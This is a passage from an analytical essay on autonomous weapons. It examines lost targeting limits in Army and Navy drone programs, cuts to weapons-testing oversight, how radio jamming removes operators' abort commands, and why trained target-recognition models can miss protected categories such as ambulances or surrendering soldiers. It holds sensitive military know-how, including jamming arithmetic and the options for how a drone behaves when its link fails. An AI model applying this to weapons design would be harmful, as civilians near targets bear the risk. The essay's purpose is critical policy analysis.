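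None of the published passages concerns a targeting limit. But Anduril advertised that soldiers had already fired 26 live howitzer missions in an exercise with the network. If such a network held a no-strike list and access included permission to edit, anyone with a login could delete a hospital from it, and investigators could not find out who had done it.

In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead work on the network's common data layer, which Breaking Defense (2026) described as the first major contract beyond the prototype. By August the Army considered the system "ready to scale", according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*. Its officials also described much stricter checks. Joe Welch, who oversees command and control modernisation, said every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it, as Axios' *How the Army is securing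 its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports. If that is right, the Army restored the missing verification before fielding the network widely. Defenders of rapid prototyping can fairly cite this case as support, because reviewers found the problems early and the developers responded.

Much of the specification remained open, however. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) compared the Army's practice of revising requirements after each test with that of leading companies, and generally approved of the Army's approach. But the detailed requirements for particular layers and units were still being developed, and Army officials had not decided what the "minimum viable product", the smallest version worth delivering, would contain. After a test in early 2026, Army evaluators deferred until later events a review of the system's vulnerabilities. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the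 end of fiscal year 2032, so a control lost between versions could be missing from a large part of the force.

Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* sets out the company's general answer to such worries, which is that "an 85 percent solution" in soldiers' hands today is far better than a perfect one that comes too late. This is persuasive for faults that soldiers notice. If a radio's range is too short, they complain and the company improves it. Soldiers are much less likely to notice a missing log or hospital check, because nothing goes wrong without it on an ordinary day. User feedback will not fix such gaps unless somebody looks for them.

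### Interfaces that nobody owns

Neither subcontract covered the munition's location error, and government offices can leave the same kind of gap. The Army has divided NGC2 into four layers (applications, data, computing infrastructure and the transport of information), each with its own program manager. On a network organised like this, a hospital's coordinates would sit in the data layer, the warning to an operator in an application, and the delivery of this morning's correction in the transport layer. All three layers could meet their requirements while the operator still sees yesterday's coordinates. The Army reduced this risk in October 2025 by placing the four managers under one executive, who can at least be made responsible for the whole path from the data to the operator.

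The Navy had a similar problem with its drones. GAO found that the technologies needed by every kind of unmanned vessel and aircraft had too few resources and no specific part of the organisation responsible for them, according to The Maritime Executive's *GAO*. In late 2025 the Navy brought about 200 projects from 25 offices under a single head. GAO also criticised the Navy for fixing the requirements of two large unmanned vessels before it had developed the technology, a problem that more detailed paperwork at the start would not have solved.

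Three accidents or near-accidents with unmanned boats in 2025 show how hard it can be to tell an interface failure from other kinds. In May the Navy was trying to launch about 30 drone boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs and went idle, and crews spent the night towing them to shore. This account comes from a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, while The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number of idled boats at over a dozen. Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that company representatives had misguided the military, and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril blamed a software fault,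 which it said it had fixed before testing resumed, and added that large trials bring together systems "built on different assumptions".

This looks like an ordinary defect. The idling may even have been a control that worked, since a boat that cannot accept its instructions is usually safer stopped than moving. But a motionless boat can still be a hazard to others at sea.

The accident of 23 June involved the opposite fault. A support boat was towing an unmanned vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that a Navy spokesperson said the vessel had received "an inadvertent command", but did not answer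 when asked whether a person or a malfunction had sent it. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone-on-drone boat collision off California* reports that a human participant sent the command. The Navy would not confirm the type of vessel, but four people told Reuters that BlackSea Technologies had built it.

A control mechanism did fail here, in the sense that people needed the engine to stay off and had no effective way to keep it off. A lockout that blocks the engine during a tow would have prevented the accident even if somebody pressed the wrong button. Perhaps nobody specified one, or it was broken, or the crew had not engaged it. This is a case of a specified control lost before fielding only if the fault arose during development. The Navy halted the activity and added safety procedures, which suggests it thought at least part of the remedy was to change how people handled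 the boats.

In July a drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second boat struck it at speed, rode over its deck and carried on. Reuters obtained videos of the crash and identified the makers as BlackSea and Saronic. Stalling is an ordinary defect, but either the moving boat's own collision avoidance or a person with a stop command should have prevented the crash. It is not clear from public accounts which of these was supposed to be working.

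The best evidence on the causes is thin. One anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that the June and July accidents both arose from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. If so, the communication failures occurred between different suppliers' products, and each supplier can plausibly blame the other. Afterwards the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied software to control some of the vessels, according to two of Reuters' sources. The pause doesn't prove that L3Harris was at fault, and the company said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment.

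### Updates and new uses

A software update can disable a limit that worked during development. In the hospital example, a programmer might rename the field that holds the 500-metre distance. If the operator's screen still sends the distance under the old name, the munition may ignore it and use the default of zero. The test results on file would come from the earlier software, which the munition no longer runs.

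Frequent updates make this more likely unless the checks are equally frequent. The Army told Axios that its cybersecurity teams continuously scan new NGC2 software, both when developers integrate it and while soldiers use it. These scans look for ways an intruder could get in. They would probably accept a hospital distance of zero, because zero is a valid number. To catch the error, developers would need to test after every update that the munition breaks off when its target is near a hospital.

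Reusing a system in new conditions can weaken a limit with no change to the code, as happened when the Army used Patriot's largely automatic design in skies full of friendly aircraft. The Navy has quickly expanded the uses of BlackSea's 16-foot boat, the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC). Sarah Weinstein, who commands a Navy drone-boat unit, said that its designers originally had "a limited skill set" in mind and that her unit had adapted it for escort, surveillance and intelligence work. In July 2026 the Navy used one in a live-fire exercise that sank two old warships off Hawaii. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) also reports that American forces had recently sent three of Saronic's Corsair boats to strike a naval maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas in Iran, the first American use of sea drones in combat.

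These events show how soon a machine can move from trials to combat, and why someone has to examine its old controls again. A surveillance boat that stops in a shipping lane is a nuisance, but one full of explosives may endanger every ship nearby. The events don't show that either boat lacked a limit it needed, or that the faults of 2025 persisted, since a year is enough time to repair software.

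### What tests measure, and who checks them

Tests that only measure how well a weapon does its job can miss the loss of a limit. In its account of the howitzer exercise, Anduril compared crews using its software, who fired "in seconds", with crews on older equipment, who struggled with delays. Speed is worth measuring because slow artillery crews may be killed, but a test of restraint has to include targets that the crew or the machine should refuse.

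Independent testers are more likely than a program's own staff to insist on such a test, because they don't need the program to succeed on schedule. The Pentagon's independent testing office is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees trials of new weapons under realistic conditions. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. It had 94 staff at the time, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he projected savings of $300 million a year. Defense One (2025) noted that the armed services would continue to test their own weapons, with a smaller office overseeing them.

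GAO examined the results in June 2026. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the order cut authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days. Staffing recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. The number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. Part of that fall came from programs that had finished testing, merged or ended, rather than from lost scrutiny. In other cases, the office decided that its oversight was no longer needed.

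The office oversees the smallest share of programs where development is fastest. By February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programs on the "middle tier" pathway, which lets the services prototype or field weapons within five years while skipping some of the usual steps. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in 2024 to expand this work. Its staff warned GAO that the services could use such pathways to avoid legally required tests. They also said that they now covered more programs, often outside their own field, and lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which matters for a munition that identifies its targets by their radar signals.

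Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO as writing that the reductions "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". GAO concluded that troops were more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability, survivability or lethality. It did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with such a fault, or one that had lost a targeting limit. The evidence shows that fewer people are checking fewer programs, but any resulting harm remains a prediction. A fully staffed office might also miss that a weapon had lost its limit on striking hospitals. Suitability can include safety, but a munition that flies well, survives and destroys radars could do well in all four of GAO's categories even if it no longer applied the no-strike list.

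The department has also removed a check at an earlier stage. The Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, a memo issued under the Pentagon's newer name, directed a council of senior officers to stop validating the individual services' requirement documents as far as the law allows. In November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That reasoning is sound if the acquisition risk is wasted money or late delivery, but the risk from a missing limit falls on the people near the target once the weapon is in use.

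Checking whether the prediction comes true has also become harder for outsiders. On 30 July 2026 the testing office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, which had often described weapons' shortcomings. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). That danger is plausible, although the reports had been public for years and adversaries presumably kept copies. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that publication helps ensure the department fixes critical deficiencies. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) adds that the law requires the office to publish online the annual reports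 it sends to Congress.

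## What happens to human control when the radio link fails?

An abort command that passes every test before delivery can still fail in the field, because it has to reach the weapon by radio and an enemy can jam the signal. Russia and Ukraine constantly jam each other's signals, and both have responded with drones that can finish an attack without their operators. This makes the drones hit more often, but nobody can call off an attack after the link is lost.

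### How jamming removes the abort command

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that carry the video or the steering commands. In open air a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so the ratio of noise to signal at the drone is

J/S = (P<sub>j</sub> / P<sub>s</sub>) × (d<sub>s</sub> / d<sub>j</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

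Here P<sub>j</sub> and P<sub>s</sub> are the power of the jammer and of the pilot's transmitter, and d<sub>j</sub> and d<sub>s</sub> are their distances from the drone. Suppose the jammer and transmitter are equally powerful, the pilot is 10 km from the drone, and the jammer is on the target vehicle. When the drone is 100 metres from the vehicle, the noise is 10,000 times stronger than the signal. Hills and directional antennas change the figures, but the link tends to fail close to the target. Sharp manoeuvres can also break the link without jamming. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* (2026) reports that the Hornet, an attack drone that communicates through Starlink satellites, can lose contact with them in a steep dive.

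Designers therefore move the last part of the pilot's job onto the drone. The pilot marks a target in the video, and a small onboard computer follows it from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it. CSIS, a Washington research institute, notes in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that Ukrainian companies are developing such software as a separate product that fits many kinds of drone. A unit can therefore add a module that changes how its drones behave when the link fails, long after anyone assessed the original design.

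When jamming cuts the radio link, an operator can lose the ability to abort an attack even if nobody has removed the abort command. The pilot of a manually flown drone must keep steering until impact, so a lost link usually ruins the attack. The drone may still crash and explode somewhere, but it will probably miss. A drone with onboard tracking continues the attack unless it receives a signal to stop, and the jammer blocks that signal. The abort button is still on the controller, and it works on a test range where nobody is jamming. Designers who rely on it are assuming that the link will last until impact, but drones have onboard tracking because the link often fails before then.

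In *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Wood, Robbins and colleagues call this use of autonomy "a fail-safe to ensure missions may still be accomplished". Engineers normally use "fail-safe" for a machine that goes into a harmless state when something breaks, such as a train whose brakes come on when they lose air pressure. An onboard tracker protects the mission instead. Wood and colleagues think the problems of such weapons will generally be limited to reliability, predictability and targeting mistakes, but even a tracker that never makes a mistake will hit a target its operator now wants to spare.

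The danger grows with the time between losing the link and hitting the target. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers a kilometre in 36 seconds. In that time a person can walk 50 metres and a car at 50 km/h can drive half a kilometre. Little is likely to change around a tank parked in an empty field, but a moving truck may have entered a village by the time the drone hits it.

### What a drone can do without its link

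| Behaviour | Military cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the launch point | The attack fails, and the drone may lead the enemy to its crew | A live warhead flies back towards friendly troops |
| Land | The attack fails, and the enemy may capture the drone | A civilian finds an unexploded warhead |
| Self-destruct | The attack fails and the drone is gone | The warhead explodes wherever the link failed, perhaps above a house |
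| Continue to the approved target | Almost none | Nobody can stop the attack if circumstances change or the tracker switches to another object |
| Search for a new target | None, and the drone may find something even if the original target has gone | The drone attacks something that no person has examined |

If a drone returns, lands or self-destructs when it loses its link, any jammer that breaks the link also stops the attack. An army that faces jamming every day has good reason to reject all three responses. Returning also requires navigation, and jamming often blocks satellite navigation. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone from the manufacturer KrattWorks that finds its position by comparing its camera's view with stored satellite images. It can then fly home, or continue through the jamming until it picks up satellite navigation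 again.

Designers can also combine these behaviours. A drone might continue its attack if it has already locked on to an approved target. Otherwise, it might climb, wait a minute for the link to return, and fly home if it doesn't. This would reduce military effectiveness much less than abandoning every attack, and no drone would choose its own target.

A drone that abandons its approved target and searches for another becomes an autonomous weapon in mid-flight, with no change to its hardware. Wood and colleagues cite the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile advertised by its makers as able to capture fixed targets automatically "in case of emergency without operator intervention". Whether that makes it an autonomous weapon depends on whether the operator has already identified the target. If an autonomous weapon can't finish an engagement within the intended time and area, US policy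 requires it to end the engagement or get an operator's input, which is impossible without a link.

### How far a munition can go

Suppose a munition flies at 100 km/h and has 30 minutes of battery left when its link fails. It can reach any point up to 100 × 0.5 = 50 km away, which gives a circle with an area of

π × 50<sup>2</sup> ≈ 7,850 square km

That is five times the area of Greater London. If the munition may not go more than 2 km from the point where it lost contact, the area is

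π × 2<sup>2</sup> ≈ 12.6 square km

or about the size of Heathrow Airport. The radius is 25 times smaller and the area 625 times smaller. In a region with one clinic for every 50 square km, the large circle would contain about 157 clinics and the small one probably none.

The munition would search only a small part of the large circle. If its camera covers a strip 400 metres wide, it can search 50 × 0.4 = 20 square km in half an hour. Nobody can say beforehand which 20 square km, so anyone estimating civilian harm has to consider all 7,850. Within the 2 km limit, the same munition could search the whole circle in about 19 minutes. The limit therefore does little to hinder the attack if the target stays inside the circle, but the attack fails if the target is a mobile launcher that drives away, which takes two minutes from the centre at 60 km/h.

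Software boundaries can enforce such a limit only if the munition can measure its own position. Without satellite navigation, a munition that holds its speed and heading in a 20 km/h crosswind drifts 10 km in half an hour, five times the permitted radius. Matching camera images to maps can correct the drift, though less reliably over snow or water. A timer could also limit the distance, and an enemy can't jam it. At 100 km/h the munition flies 2 km in 72 seconds, so ending the attack then would keep it within 2.4 km even with a 20 km/h tailwind. That is enough time to finish most attacks on an approved target, but not to search for long.

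### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that a drone attacked people without a radio link comes from Libya. In March 2020, forces of the UN-backed government broke out of Tripoli and pursued the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. A panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo reported to the UN Security Council (2021) that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to their operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

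The word "find" suggests that the drones searched for targets rather than just continuing to ones an operator had approved. But the panel did not describe how the drones had been set up, and the word "or" leaves open which kind of drone made the attacks. The Kargu-2 can also fly under manual control, and bne IntelliNews' *Turkey 'possibly behind world's first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone'* points out that the panel did not establish which mode the operators had used. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) observes that the panel also did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

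Some accounts made the evidence look stronger than it was. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the ICRC's online casebook, reprints an article in which The Verge says that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the attacks. In the panel's full text, that phrase comes right after a mention of Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems and most naturally refers to the Pantsir systems. The panel's sources for this part of its report included confidential military sources, so outsiders cannot check the basis for the claim.

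Two specialists interviewed by The Verge disagreed about how to read the report. Zachary Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning to identify targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, but said we do not necessarily know if it was. He added that long-range missiles and howitzers had taken part in the same fighting, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon. McDonald's caution seems right, because Kallenborn himself observed that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same whether or not it is operating autonomously. Witnesses could not have told the difference, so investigators would need the drone's logs or settings.

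STM, the manufacturer, denied the claim. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel at any time before the drone strikes, according to EurAsian Times. He said that STM used autonomy only for navigation and for telling people, animals and vehicles apart. İsmail Demir, a Turkish official, also rejected the report. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as saying that the procedure for "issuing the final order works very clearly".

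These denials deserve some weight, because STM knows its product better than the panel did. But a cancel command needs a link, so Güleryüz's answer doesn't settle what a Kargu-2 does without one. An operator could also give a clear order to attack and then have no way to call the drone back. In 2025, STM announced a version of the Kargu that homes in on radio signals, and Güleryüz called it "fully autonomous". This is poor evidence about what happened in 2020, because that version is a different model and manufacturers use the phrase loosely.

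### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

The evidence from Ukraine is much better, though most of it comes from soldiers, officials and manufacturers with a stake in the technology. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War published *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. The use of AI has since spread. Trench Art, a military affairs site, says Ukraine began using AI targeting on a large scale in 2025 on its short-range FPV drones and in 2026 on its fixed-wing, medium-range drones.

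In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Jack" listed the functions that existed, which he called "task-level autonomy": automatic tracking, assisted navigation, guidance in the final approach and locking on to a target by sight. In most accounts a person chooses the target first. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now works as an analyst for Ukraine's 413th regiment of unmanned systems, told Business Insider that all the systems then on the battlefield kept a human in control to a considerable degree, the news agency UNIAN reported in August 2026. The Russian developers of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone whose serial production they announced in May 2025, say that it can strike on its own after an operator has determined the target, according to the Institute for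 the Study of War.

However, an operator may exercise little judgement when choosing a target. Radio Svoboda quotes one admirer of such software as saying that the AI can detect a target from a kilometre away and frame it with a square when "you" may not see it at all. An operator who then approves the target is relying on the software to have identified it correctly. *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, from Euromaidan Press, describes a captured video in which a Ukrainian drone's screen shows several losses of signal, then a message that the drone is awaiting confirmation of its target, and about six seconds later the drone has locked on. Six seconds may be enough for a pilot who has been watching the vehicle for a minute, but it is very little for one whose picture has just returned.

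Some drones appear to find targets without an operator. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled attack drones close to Russian air bases in trucks and, by its own account, hit 41 aircraft. It said that some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. People had chosen the bases and the type of target in advance, but the drones may have selected which aircraft to hit. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry says that its long-range drones switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach and identify military equipment in live video. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) described an operator guiding a drone to an area, which the drone then searches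 by itself. He warned that an error during a long autonomous flight, such as one of 200 km, could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

Official descriptions can also make a drone sound more autonomous than it is. The ministry says that the LITAVR, a drone that intercepts other drones, "identifies the target" and guides itself until it hits. But *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* (2026), which relays a report by Defender Media, explains that the operator confirms the target by sight, usually within 2 km, and presses a button. While the drone steers itself, the pilot can still control its thrust or blow it up, as long as the link lasts. If the link fails, only something already on board, such as a timer, can stop the attack.

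Reports of success rates are sparse for a technology in such wide use. In November 2024, The Christian Science Monitor reported a Ukrainian official's estimate that most FPV units had a hit rate of 30 to 50 per cent, and new pilots as low as 10 per cent, mainly because of jamming. The official predicted a rate of about 80 per cent with AI. A Forbes headline that Euromaidan Press linked to claims the same 80 per cent for Ukrainian AI drones, but adds that human pilots remain superior. Because the two figures are the same round number, some reports may be presenting a prediction as a measured result.

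A hit rate also counts hits on the object the tracker followed even if that object wasn't what the operator believed it was. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot called Mex recalls a strike at 20 km on "what appeared to be" a Russian tank. He says the strike would have been impossible without AI guidance.

### Is onboard guidance safer than unguided fire?

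Many shells or unguided drones miss, and some of those misses hit civilians, so a weapon that hits its chosen target more often should do less harm. A new pilot with a hit rate of 10 per cent misses nine times for every hit on average, while a hit rate of 80 per cent means one miss for every four hits. The argument for letting a drone continue to an approved target after the link fails is strong when the drone replaces artillery shells, because a crew can't recall a shell either and so loses no ability to abort.

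It is weaker when the alternative is a piloted drone, because a lost link would have stopped some attacks on the wrong target. Suppose that each kind of drone makes 1,000 attacks, 50 of them aimed at the wrong target, such as a civilian truck. Pilots with a working link notice half of these mistakes and call off the attack. With onboard tracking, the link always fails after the drone locks on, so nobody can call off the attack. The hit rates below, 40 and 80 per cent, are in line with the Ukrainian official's figures, and the other numbers are invented.

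| Result of 1,000 attacks | Piloted drone | Onboard tracking, no abort |
|---|---|---|
| Called off | 25 | 0 |
| Right target hit | 380 | 760 |
| Wrong target hit | 10 | 40 |
| Missed | 585 | 200 |

For every 100 correct hits, the piloted drones hit 2.6 wrong targets and miss 154 times, while the tracking drones hit 5.3 wrong targets and miss 26 times. Which does less harm depends on where the misses land. If more than about one miss in 50 hurts civilians as badly as hitting a wrong target, the tracking drones are safer. The piloted drones are safer over empty fields, where misses rarely hurt anyone. If the link survived and operators of the tracking drones could call off half of the strikes on wrong targets, those drones would hit 2.6 wrong targets for every 100 correct hits, the same as the piloted drones, and would still miss far less often. The harm here comes from losing the abort command,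 and accurate guidance can increase it.

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that human operators also make terrible mistakes. Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, set out their case in a 2013 report that Rešlová reprints: machines should be judged against the people who would otherwise decide, "which is not always a very high standard". That is a fair test, but passing it requires evidence of how often a machine attacks the wrong thing, which the Ukrainian hit rates don't provide.

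This arithmetic does not apply to a munition that searches for a new target, because no one has chosen what it will hit. Its accuracy may not make it safer than an unguided shell. The shell usually lands near where its crew aimed, while a munition with half an hour of battery and no area limit may accurately hit a bus 50 km away.

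## Why can a trained model lack a limit its designers assumed?

A munition that searches for its own targets will attack a bus if its software classifies the bus as a target. In older weapons, an engineer wrote the target profile, for example as a list of radar signals. In many newer ones, a machine-learning model derives the profile from examples, and nobody writes it down. The designers may assume the model has learned to exclude ambulances even though nothing in its training concerned ambulances.

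### How a model acquires its target profile

Suppose a company wants a camera that can find mobile rocket launchers. It collects n images, and people label each one "launcher" or "other". The model is a function f containing millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which turns an image x into a score for each label. The company also chooses an objective, a formula ℓ that measures how far the model's output is from the correct label y. Training adjusts the weights to make the average error as small as possible:

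minimise (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(x<sub>i</sub>), y<sub>i</sub>)

A trained model's target profile is contained in its weights, which training computes from the images, the labels and the objective. A rule that is absent from all three has no effect on the weights. Developers often start from a model that somebody else trained on everyday pictures, so those images and labels affect the weights too. Suppose that no image shows an ambulance, no label names one, and the objective penalizes mistaking an ambulance for a launcher no more than mistaking a rock for one. The model may still give ambulances low scores because they don't look much like launchers, but nobody has given it a limit that excludes them. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the specification lacks a prohibition that the requirement contains.

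### Missing labels

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a protected category can disappear. The researchers, from European institutes and arms companies including Kongsberg and Rheinmetall, tested how well freely available models trained on civilian pictures could find people and vehicles in military scenes. One of the civilian training sets has 365 categories, including "ambulance" and "fire truck". To make the models comparable, the researchers merged these two and 24 others, including sailboats and hot-air balloons, into a single class called "vehicle". Tanks and civilian vans also shared one class in the military test images. All people were labelled "person", whether they were soldiers with raised hands or soldiers aiming rifles.

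Tests using these labels could not reveal the loss, because a model scored as well for finding a van as for finding a tank. Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge that an operator would have to judge whether each detected object was a threat, and say they did not intend the models for operational use, so the study is not evidence that any fielded weapon treats ambulances as targets. But the original labels distinguished ambulances, and the researchers discarded that distinction for a reason unrelated to the law of war. A weapons developer combining several datasets could easily do the same.

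Surrender is harder to label than an ambulance. *Twenty seconds to comply* (Sparrow, 2015) argued that robots would struggle to recognise surrender because their sensors give a poor picture of the world and the signals depend on context. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) adds that a soldier laying down a weapon and raising his hands may produce sensor readings similar to those of a soldier about to shoulder one. People who label photographs might also disagree about what counts as surrender. The ICRC notes that some states, including France and Belgium, regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, regard it as an offer to negotiate.

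*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) replies that the law protects soldiers who *clearly* express an intention to surrender, so a machine need not work out what they are thinking. It argues that machines can reliably recognise gestures such as raised hands, and that some platforms already do. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) describes a simpler case, in which a standard detection program found the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile hospital. But many protected people carry no such sign, and *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out that a machine would usually have to infer their status from their situation, for example from an injury.

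These replies make a good case that developers could train a model to recognise clear surrender, but that doesn't help if the developers never included a label for surrender. *Bombs, Bots* itself holds that combat systems must be able to respond to expressed surrender. It also says that, to protect wounded soldiers, attackers must either be able to recognise incapacity or be limited to attacking enemies who are clearly not incapacitated. A model with a single "person" class could not meet either requirement.

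### Proxies for legal status

Developers can include every relevant label and still base the labels on the wrong thing. Whether an object is a lawful target depends on what it contributes to the enemy's military action, which a camera cannot record. People labelling images therefore rely on a visible proxy, such as a vehicle's shape or the presence of a gun.

The standard example of a misleading proxy comes from American hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined a widely used program for finding patients who needed extra care. The program predicted the cost of a patient's care rather than the patient's illness. Black patients had less access to care, which lowered their costs, so they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A program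 like this can predict costs accurately and still miss patients who need extra care.

A gun is a similarly poor proxy for a fighter. *Targeting people* (2019), by the British disarmament group Article 36, argues that detecting a firearm would not be enough to settle its holder's legal category. The ICRC describes a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he steals them for personal gain, he remains protected, but if he steals them to help the enemy, an attacker may lawfully target him during the theft. Both thefts could produce the same image x, and f(x) has only one value, so no amount of training on such images would let the model tell them apart.

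More information would solve some of these problems. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which concerns civilian uses, distinguishes things nobody can observe from things somebody could measure but doesn't. A thief's motive is usually unobservable, but somebody could find out who is in a truck. The ICRC warns that a weapon meant for utility trucks carrying enemy soldiers could easily attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. A person who watched a truck for ten minutes might well see who was inside, but a model that scores single images has only the truck's outline.

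Proxies work much better for objects such as tanks and warships, which are military by nature. *Bombs, Bots* concedes that an anti-tank weapon may attack civilian construction vehicles that match its profile, but argues that this makes particular uses unlawful rather than the weapon itself. The argument depends on commanders knowing which objects match the profile. They could read a handwritten profile and see that it might include bulldozers, but they won't know whether a learned profile does unless somebody has tested the model on bulldozers and told them the result.

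### Unfamiliar objects and conditions

A classifier can also go wrong because it has no way to answer "none of these". Many classifiers turn their raw scores z into percentages with a formula called softmax:

p<sub>k</sub> = e<sup>z<sub>k</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>z<sub>j</sub></sup>

Here p<sub>k</sub> is the percentage for class k, and the sum covers all the model's classes, so the percentages always add up to 100. Suppose a model's only classes are tank, rocket launcher and car, and its camera is pointed at a combine harvester. The raw scores are 2 for a tank, 0 for a launcher and −1 for a car. Softmax turns these into about 84, 11 and 4 per cent, and the operator's screen shows a tank with 84 per cent confidence. The figure means only that the harvester looks more like a tank than like a launcher or a car.

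*OSAD* (2024), a study of aircraft detection in radar images, explains that ordinary training assumes only known classes will appear. In *open-set recognition*, the model must also assign unfamiliar objects to an extra "unknown" class. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) trained a radar classifier on seven types of vehicle and withheld three others from the same collection to test whether the model would reject them. In general, methods better at telling the known types apart were also better at rejecting unknown ones. But the three withheld types were a tank and two armoured troop carriers, so success on them is only weak evidence that a model would reject a school bus.

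A warning to the operator can help when a model is unsure. Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a hypothetical submarine crew whose software cannot classify a boat as military or civilian. A coloured overlay shows that the boat's harpoon has raised its "military" score, and the crew can see that it is a fishing boat. This works because the score is ambiguous and someone looks at the overlay, whereas a score as high as the harvester's 84 per cent would not trigger a warning.

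A model can fail in new conditions even when the objects are familiar. Liezenga and colleagues trained one of their best models further on drone footage of Chinese cities. Its score for finding people and vehicles in aerial military images rose from 17.5 to 27.1 out of 100, but its score on ground images fell from 26.9 to 18.9. On a stricter measure, none of the models reached 10 for small objects in the aerial images. The researchers recorded all the aerial images in France and all the ground images in Norway, so some of the difference may come from the place rather than the camera angle. Some of the low scores also make the failure look worse than it was. In one example, the model found a tank but drew a box around it that left out the gun barrel, which is unsurprising because the drone footage contained no tanks. A designer who assumed that the model recognised tanks by their guns would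 have been wrong.

### Models with equal scores that behave differently

Models trained on the same data can make different mistakes, so bad training data is not the only problem, and testers cannot look for the mistakes just once. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process *underspecified* if it could produce many models that perform equally well on held-out test data, meaning images of the same kind that were kept out of training. Others had already noticed that different models can fit the same data equally well, but D'Amour and colleagues showed how much this matters in practical systems.

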